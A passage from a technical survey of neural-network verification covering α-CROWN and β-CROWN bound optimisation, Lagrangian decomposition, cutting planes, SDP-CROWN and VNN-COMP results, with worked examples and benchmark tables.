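| Steps taken | α1 | α2 | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
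| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.172 | −0.314 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.213 | −0.294 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.398 | −0.201 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.656 | −0.072 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.957 | 0.079 |

The first step lands on the saddle point, where both derivatives are 0. Plain gradient ascent would stay there, but Adam's average still includes the previous gradient, so Adam lowers both slopes further. By the third step α1 is 0, and from then on raising α2 always improves the bound.

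Starting from α1 = 1, α2 = 0, Adam also escapes from the ridge and proves the property after nine steps. Its rescaling helps because it moves α1 by 0.27 as soon as its derivative is −0.135, while a plain step of size 0.5 would move α1 by 0.07. An example with two slopes is too small to show that Adam avoids local optima in general. But a shortfall measured with one optimiser may not occur with another, so researchers should report both the optimiser and the step size.

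### An experiment that would isolate local optima

The following experiment would separate the four causes.

1. Compute the pre-activation bounds once by backward propagation and keep them fixed throughout.
2. Solve the linear program with these limits, and record the solver's lower and upper estimates of the optimum so that its error is known.
3. Run α-CROWN from CROWN's slopes, with separate slopes for each output, and record the best bound after 20, 100, 300 and several thousand steps.
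4. Repeat the run from random slopes, with several step sizes and with both plain gradient ascent and Adam.
5. Start one more run from the slopes α = γ/(μ + γ) that correspond to the linear program's optimal multipliers.
6. Repeat the runs with shared slopes.

If more steps in the third stage close a gap, the gap came from slow convergence. If the bound has settled but another starting point closes the remaining gap, the first run was stuck. The fifth stage checks the method itself, because that run should start at the LP bound, apart from solver error and the corner cases in which slopes cannot represent the multipliers. The difference between the bounds with separate and shared slopes shows how much sharing loosens the bound, and an attack or exact solver shows how much the relaxation loses.

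It would also help to record the coefficients of the unstable neurons when each run stops. If the limits follow from the earlier triangles, a local optimum can lie below the LP bound only if at least one of these coefficients is 0. A run that stops below the LP bound with no coefficient near 0 has probably not converged.

The results would be easiest to compare by the share of the possible improvement that tuning achieves, which is the tuned bound minus CROWN's bound, divided by the LP bound minus CROWN's bound. On the example network, CROWN gives −0.4 and the LP bound is 0.1, so a run that ends at −0.15 achieves half of the possible improvement. This measure reflects progress on properties that remain unproved, which the percentage of certified images does not.

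Much of the software for this experiment already exists. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN passes α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds to a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. Letting the solver's binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into the linear program with triangle relaxations. The experiment requires solving only one such program for each output bound, whereas LP-ALL also requires solving two for every unstable hidden neuron.

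## Closing the gap with other solvers, branching and tighter relaxations

How to improve a weak bound depends on why it is weak. If gradient ascent has stopped below the LP bound, a different solver can close the gap. If the LP bound itself is too low, the verifier has to split the problem or use a tighter relaxation of the neurons.

### Lagrangian decomposition

The dual of the linear program is concave in its multipliers, and ridges appear only when slopes replace the multipliers. Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel and others proposed for verification in 2020, does not use slopes. It makes two copies of each value that enters a ReLU. The earlier layers determine one copy, the ReLU receives the other, and a multiplier ρ penalises any difference between them.

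On the example network, only the input of the outer neuron needs two copies, zA and zB. The method minimises

y1 and y2 being the two neurons' outputs, y2 − y1/2 + x + 0.6 + ρ(zA − zB), with zA = y1 − x − 1/2,

while each neuron stays inside its own triangle. Only the constraint zA = zB connected the two neurons, so without it the problem separates into two parts. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so comparing three corners solves each part. With limits of −1/2 and 1/2 for the outer neuron, the result is

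q(ρ) = min(−0.4 + ρ/2, 0.6 − ρ/2, 1.1 − ρ/2) + min(ρ/2, 0, 1/2 − ρ/2).

Every value of q is a certified bound, because the penalty is 0 whenever the copies agree. q is also concave, because it is a sum of minima of linear functions. It rises from −0.4 at ρ = 0 to its peak of 0.1, the LP bound, at ρ = 1. The multiplier ρ replaces α2. There is no ridge because the minimum over the inner triangle replaces α1, the slope whose bad value blocked gradient ascent.

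Decomposition also enforces l ≤ z ≤ u at each neuron, which a backward pass does not. With l = −1, u = 0.5 and earlier layers that allow z to reach 1, the best slopes gave a lower bound of −2/3 on −ReLU(z). Decomposition gives the LP bound of −0.5, at ρ = 0.

One iteration of decomposition takes about as much computation as one iteration of α-CROWN. Decomposition multiplies by each weight matrix once to find the best corners and once more to compare the copies, while α-CROWN runs one backward pass and differentiates through it. Decomposition can also process all layers at once, whereas a backward pass has to go through them in order.

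Decomposition typically needs hundreds of iterations to get close to the LP bound, according to Wang and colleagues, whose competing method uses 20. A likely reason is that each multiplier interacts directly only with the neighbouring layers, so a change near the output takes many iterations to affect the first layer. Decomposition is guaranteed to converge to the LP bound, but joint optimisation can sometimes exceed that bound because it tunes the pre-activation bounds along with the output bound, which decomposition cannot easily do.

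### How a split multiplier enters the backward pass

Branch and bound narrows the gap between the LP bound and the true minimum. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If the lower bound is at least 0 in both cases, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits another neuron in each unproved case. The lowest bound among the current cases is a certified bound for the whole region, even if the verifier stops early.

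A plain backward pass treats the split neuron as linear but still minimises over the whole input region, including inputs that belong to the other case. β-CROWN corrects this with a split multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. When the backward pass reaches the neuron, it adds

−βz in the case z ≥ 0, or +βz in the case z ≤ 0.

Within its case, each term is at most 0, so the result is still a lower bound. In code, this only means adding β or −β to one coefficient before multiplying by the next weight matrix. With β = 0, the pass is the same as CROWN's.

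In the case z ≥ 0, the derivative of the bound with respect to β is −ẑ, where ẑ is the pass's estimate of the value entering the neuron at the minimising input. If ẑ is negative, the minimising input violates that assumption, and gradient ascent raises β. The verifier tunes β and the slopes together, and clips β at 0.

Suppose the search on the example network has stopped on the ridge at α1 = 1, α2 = 1/2, with a bound of −0.15. Splitting the inner neuron gives the following two bounds, if the outer neuron keeps its old limits:

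- For x ≥ 0, the bound is 0.6 − α2/2 − |1/2 − β|.
- For x ≤ 0, the bound is −0.4 + α2/2 − β.

In the case x ≥ 0, the bound is still −0.15 at β = 0, because the pass places the minimum at x = −1. Raising β to 1/2 lifts the bound to 0.35. In the case x ≤ 0, β stays at 0 and ascent raises α2 from 1/2 to 1, which gives a bound of 0.1. Both cases are now proved. The split removed α1 from the problem, which also removed the ridge. Branching can therefore also make up for a missed LP optimum, although the verifier may need many extra cases in a large network.

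### When the bound is concave in β

If the slopes are fixed and no coefficient changes sign, the final coefficients of the pass are linear in β. The bound is then a minimum of linear functions of β, so it is concave in β. Wang and colleagues state this result without the condition on signs. However, the multiplier of a late-layer neuron changes the coefficients of earlier neurons, and when one of those coefficients changes sign, the pass switches between the lower line and the chord.

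The bound remains concave in β through such a switch if the lines of the earlier layers imply l ≤ z ≤ u. In that case, Lyu and colleagues' optimality result shows that the pass finds the exact minimum over the set the lines enclose. The objective is linear in β at each point of this set, so its minimum over the set is concave in β.

Without the condition, concavity can fail. With limits of −1 and 0.5, the chord has height 2/3 at z = 1, below the lower line of slope 1. If a coefficient changes sign there, the bound can have a kink that bends upwards. This can happen in practice because verifiers often compute l and u with slopes that differ from those in the output pass. The bound remains valid, but gradient ascent on β may stop too early.

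Concavity in β does not extend to the slopes and multipliers together, since a slope multiplies a coefficient that may contain β.

### What completeness requires

A complete verifier settles every property, given enough time. The argument that β-CROWN is complete uses the fact that N unstable neurons give at most 2^N fully split cases. In each case, the network is linear and the split assumptions are linear constraints on the input. The only parameters to optimise are the multipliers β. The bound is concave in β without further conditions, and by strong duality, its maximum equals the exact minimum in that case.

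Plain CROWN lacks this guarantee even after every split. On the example network, the case in which both neurons are on is impossible, because x ≥ 0 makes the outer neuron receive −1/2. A pass without multipliers gives a bound of −0.4 for this case and can't dismiss it. With multipliers β1 and β2 for the inner and outer neurons, the bound is

0.1 + β2/2 − |1/2 − β1|.

At β1 = 1/2 this is positive, and it grows without limit as β2 increases. An impossible case always has an unbounded dual, so the verifier can discard it once the bound passes 0. Xu and colleagues' method had no split multipliers and needed a linear-programming solver to detect such cases.

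The proof assumes that the search over β converges, but a fixed number of steps does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 for β, reduced by 2 per cent after every step. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, so one run can move a multiplier by only about 0.8. For fully split cases they propose a line search, which tries different step lengths along the gradient and keeps the best.

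A line search can fail too, because the bound has kinks. Suppose f = −1 in a fully split case whose assumptions are 3x − 1 ≥ 0 and −3x − 1 ≥ 0, with x between −1 and 1. No input satisfies both. The bound is

−1 + β1 + β2 − 3|β1 − β2|,

which grows without limit if both multipliers rise together. When they are equal, however, x = 1 and x = −1 both minimise the pass. A program that picks one of these inputs gets a gradient of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), and any step in either direction lowers the bound, so the line search stays where it is. Constant steps of 0.1 times the gradient alternate between the two directions, and from β1 = β2 = 0 the bound becomes positive after eight steps.

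Completeness therefore requires either a search guaranteed to converge on concave functions with kinks, such as gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps, or an exact solver for fully split cases. With such a search, a property whose true minimum is exactly 0 may still be undecided, because the bound can approach 0 from below without reaching it. These limits rarely matter in practice, since the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time long before it splits every neuron.

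### β-CROWN's results in 2021

The first tests used the same three CIFAR-10 networks, properties and time limit as the earlier comparison of branching with and without joint optimisation. The table includes two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB computes actual bounds for a shortlist of candidates. The active-set method, by De Palma and others, uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle and keeps only a small fraction of its many constraints at a time. Each entry gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

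| Bounding method and branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver, BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | 808 (20%) | 506 (10%) | 266 (4%) |
| Tuned slopes without split multipliers | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Active sets, BaBSR | 382 (7%) | 166 (3%) | 190 (2%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 11 (0%) |
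| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 6 (0%) |

With the same branching rule, β-CROWN was faster than Lagrangian decomposition on every network because it could process more cases per second. On Base with BaBSR, the linear-programming solver handled about 0.4 cases per second, decomposition about 240 and β-CROWN about 2,250. β-CROWN processed more than twice as many cases as decomposition and still finished in less than a third of the time. The active-set method needed only 12,004 cases on average, compared with β-CROWN's 509,609, but it was still slower because its tighter bounds took longer to compute. The figures for the other methods come from their own developers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap.

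Wang and colleagues also compared β-CROWN with methods that tighten the relaxation instead of splitting. PRIMA adds linear constraints that each involve several neurons, and SDP-FO solves a semidefinite relaxation. The table shows the percentage of images each method certified, alongside the results of joint optimisation without splits.

| Network | Joint optimisation | PRIMA | SDP-FO | β-CROWN, FSB | No attack found |
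|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 14.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 25.0 | 37.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 57.5 |

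On the MNIST network, branching raised the share of images verified from 14 to 70.5 per cent. Branching splits the problem into thousands of cases, and although the convex relaxation barrier still limits the bound for each case, it does not limit the bound they give together. β-CROWN took between 6 and 50 seconds per image, while SDP-FO took more than 20 hours. On several CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN verified only slightly more images than PRIMA, and on CNN-B-Adv the share it verified was still 18.5 percentage points below the share that withstood the attack.

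### Splitting smooth activations

A ReLU becomes linear on each side of a split at 0, but a sigmoid or GELU remains curved on both sides of any split. GenBaB, the method of Shi, Jin and colleagues for general nonlinearities, therefore has to choose both which neuron to split and where to split it, using a precomputed table for the split point.

Split multipliers work the same way at any point p. The pass adds −β(z − p) for the case z ≥ p and +β(z − p) for the case z ≤ p. The only difference from a ReLU split is the constant βp.

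On [−1, 1], the HardSwish activation equals z²/6 + z/2, and its chord lies 1/6 above its tangent at the midpoint. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces this gap to 1/24 in each half, and every further halving divides it by four. The gap never reaches 0, so branching may only approach the true minimum. In principle, finitely many splits are enough to verify a property that holds with some margin, but halving the intervals of n neurons creates 2^n cases. Wang and colleagues list the difficulty of guaranteeing completeness for such activations as a limitation of their approach.

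### Cutting planes from cases already proved

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. BICCOS, a method from 2024, derives such constraints from branch and bound. Once the verifier has proved the property for one combination of neuron states, no counterexample can have that combination, so a constraint can exclude it from the rest of the search.

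To write the constraint, one gives each unstable neuron a variable p that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The two upper constraints

y ≤ up and y ≤ z − l(1 − p)

are exact for these two values. If p may take any value between 0 and 1, they allow the same outputs as the chord, so the new variables make no difference until a cut links them.

In an earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) had a true maximum of 2 on the square [−1, 1]², but the triangle relaxation allowed 3. If both neurons are on, the sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. That proves the upper bound in this case and yields the cut

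p1 + p2 ≤ 1

for the remaining inputs. Since u = 2 for both neurons, the sum of their outputs is at most 2(p1 + p2), so the cut lowers the relaxation's bound from 3 to 2. One proved case and one cut are enough here, while ordinary branching needs three cases.

The cut is useful because it applies outside the branch that produced it. In deeper searches, a proved case may involve dozens of splits, and a cut that excludes only that exact combination achieves little. BICCOS therefore tries to drop splits that the proof did not need, so that the cut excludes more combinations. Each cut then enters the backward pass with its own non-negative multiplier, much as a split does.

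How much cuts help depends on what makes the relaxation loose. Chiu and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on 14 networks for inputs in a Euclidean ball, with 150 seconds per image. BICCOS certified more images on eight of the networks, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the same number on the other six. On the MNIST network CNN-small ADV, it certified 3.5 per cent of images and β-CROWN certified 2.5 per cent, although the attack failed on 98.5 per cent.

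### Standings in the annual competition

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It won VNN-COMP in 2021 with the highest total score, when β-CROWN was new, and came first again in 2025 among seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

| Place in 2025 | Tool | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Tuned bounds, branching and cuts |
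| 2 | NeuralSAT | Learning from conflicts, as in logic solvers |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes with branching |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes with input refinement |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets |
| 7 | SobolBox | – |

Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. NeuralSAT also uses α-CROWN for its bounds, so the top two tools differ mainly in how they organise the search. NeuralSAT's developers stress that it runs without tuning for individual benchmarks.

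Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark set received 100, and gave no bonus for speed. The rankings therefore reflect coverage as well as the quality of the bounds. CORA came fourth although it entered only nine sets, while α,β-CROWN entered every set. PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding, a stricter form of soundness that earns no extra points.

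The next edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026, and Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced procedures similar to those of recent years. The organisers ran all tools on standard hardware with parameters that the tools' developers had supplied (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Such a competition compares complete, carefully configured programs, so it can't show how much of a tool's score comes from its slope tuning.

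### Replacing the box with a ball

Branching works less well when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, because the pre-activation bounds replace the ball with a box. In n dimensions, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the ball when it constructs the relaxation's lines.

Consider the function −(ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(x100)) on the ball of radius 1 around 0. Its true minimum is −10. Each neuron has limits −1 and 1, so a backward pass uses the chord (x + 1)/2 and gets

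−(x1 + … + x100)/2 − 50.

The minimum over the ball is −55. The pass uses the ball in this last step, which lowers the bound by only 5. The loss comes from the constant 50, because the chords allow all the outputs to be 1/2 when all the inputs are 0.

Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, a tighter constant needs an upper bound on the sum of the terms |x|/2. For any λ > 0,

|x|/2 ≤ λx²/2 + 1/(8λ).

On the ball the squares add up to at most 1, so the sum of the 100 terms is at most λ/2 + 100/(8λ), which equals 5 at λ = 5. The slopes stay the same, the constant falls from 50 to 5, and the bound becomes −10, which is exact. SDP-CROWN tunes λ by gradient ascent together with the slopes, and any positive λ gives a valid bound.

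Chiu and colleagues claim that α-CROWN loses nothing in its choice of lines over a box. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because setting every slope to 0 attains the exact minimum over the box without tuning. A neuron with a positive coefficient then contributes its minimum of 0, and the chord used for a negative coefficient is exact at the upper limit. Slopes need tuning because the values entering different neurons depend on the same inputs, a dependence the box ignores.

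### Following the ball through a weight matrix

SDP-CROWN works best on networks whose training limits how fast the outputs can change. After each layer, it encloses the possible values in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually tilts and flattens the true set of values, so the ellipsoid fits it badly.

For example, let z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2, with x in the unit disc. The difference z1 − z2 equals 0.2·x2, so it is at most 0.2. SDP-CROWN's formula encloses the possible values of (z1, z2) in a disc of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2. The box allows slightly more than 2, so the disc barely improves on it. The disc's bound is 10 times too large, and this factor is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest for the matrix that maps x to z. The ratio can be far higher in a trained network.

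The successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, represents the set as {Wx + b : x in the previous ellipsoid}. This is exact for the first layer, and the only errors in later layers come from earlier ones. It also tunes the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN even where another slope would fit the smaller set better.

The exact version would require a solver to check at every step that σ is at least the largest eigenvalue of a large, dense matrix M. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a simpler sufficient condition: for some positive numbers l1, l2 and so on,

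σ ≥ M_ii + Σ (l_j/l_i)·|M_ij| for every row i,

where the sum runs over the other columns j. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 10), the largest eigenvalue is about 10.42. Equal values of l require σ ≥ 12, but l2/l1 = 4.71 brings the requirement down to 10.42. The verifier tunes these numbers as well. In convolutional layers most entries of M are 0, which keeps the computation manageable on a graphics processor.

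The main tests used the five networks mentioned earlier, which were trained without limiting how fast their outputs can change. The table gives the percentage of images each method certified. Methods that use branching had up to 150 seconds per image.

| Network | No attack found | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
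| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 98 | 3 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 75.5 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

Chiu and colleagues report improvements of "17% to 57.5%", and of 27% to 63.5% with branching. These are percentage points over the best earlier method on each network, which was SDP-CROWN on four networks and BICCOS on CNN-A-Adv. The relative gains are larger. On CNN-small ADV, the verified share rose from 33 to 90.5 per cent.

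On nine networks trained to change their outputs slowly, the new method without branching certified 2 to 11.5 points more than SDP-CROWN. The largest gain was on a fully connected MNIST network where BICCOS already did better than SDP-CROWN, so the new method beat the best earlier method there by 3.5 points.

The tighter bounds take longer to compute. On the five networks in the table, the new method averaged between 4 and 25 seconds per image without branching, compared with about 2.5 for α-CROWN. During branching, it keeps the most computationally demanding parameters at the values it found before the first split. The theory covers other distance measures, but these experiments used only Euclidean distance, so they don't test whether the gain is similar when every pixel can change independently. So far, the method supports only ReLU networks.

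### Using expensive relaxations selectively

The second-order cone method of Maleki and colleagues links neurons with less computation than a full semidefinite program. For a selected pair of values a and b, it introduces one variable for the product ab and one for each square, and requires the square of the first variable to be at most the product of the other two. It chooses pairs using a score equal to the width of a neuron's interval times the size of its coefficient in the output bound. If the pre-activation bounds stay the same, adding more pairs never loosens the bound.

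A procedure called CORE decides when to use such methods. A bound that is quick to compute often rules out most of the wrong classes for an image. For each wrong class, CORE tries the verifiers from fastest to slowest and moves on to the next class as soon as one succeeds. If every verifier fails for some class, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified. On a fully connected MNIST network, CORE certified as many images as running the semidefinite method on every class and reduced the average time by up to 86.3 per cent.
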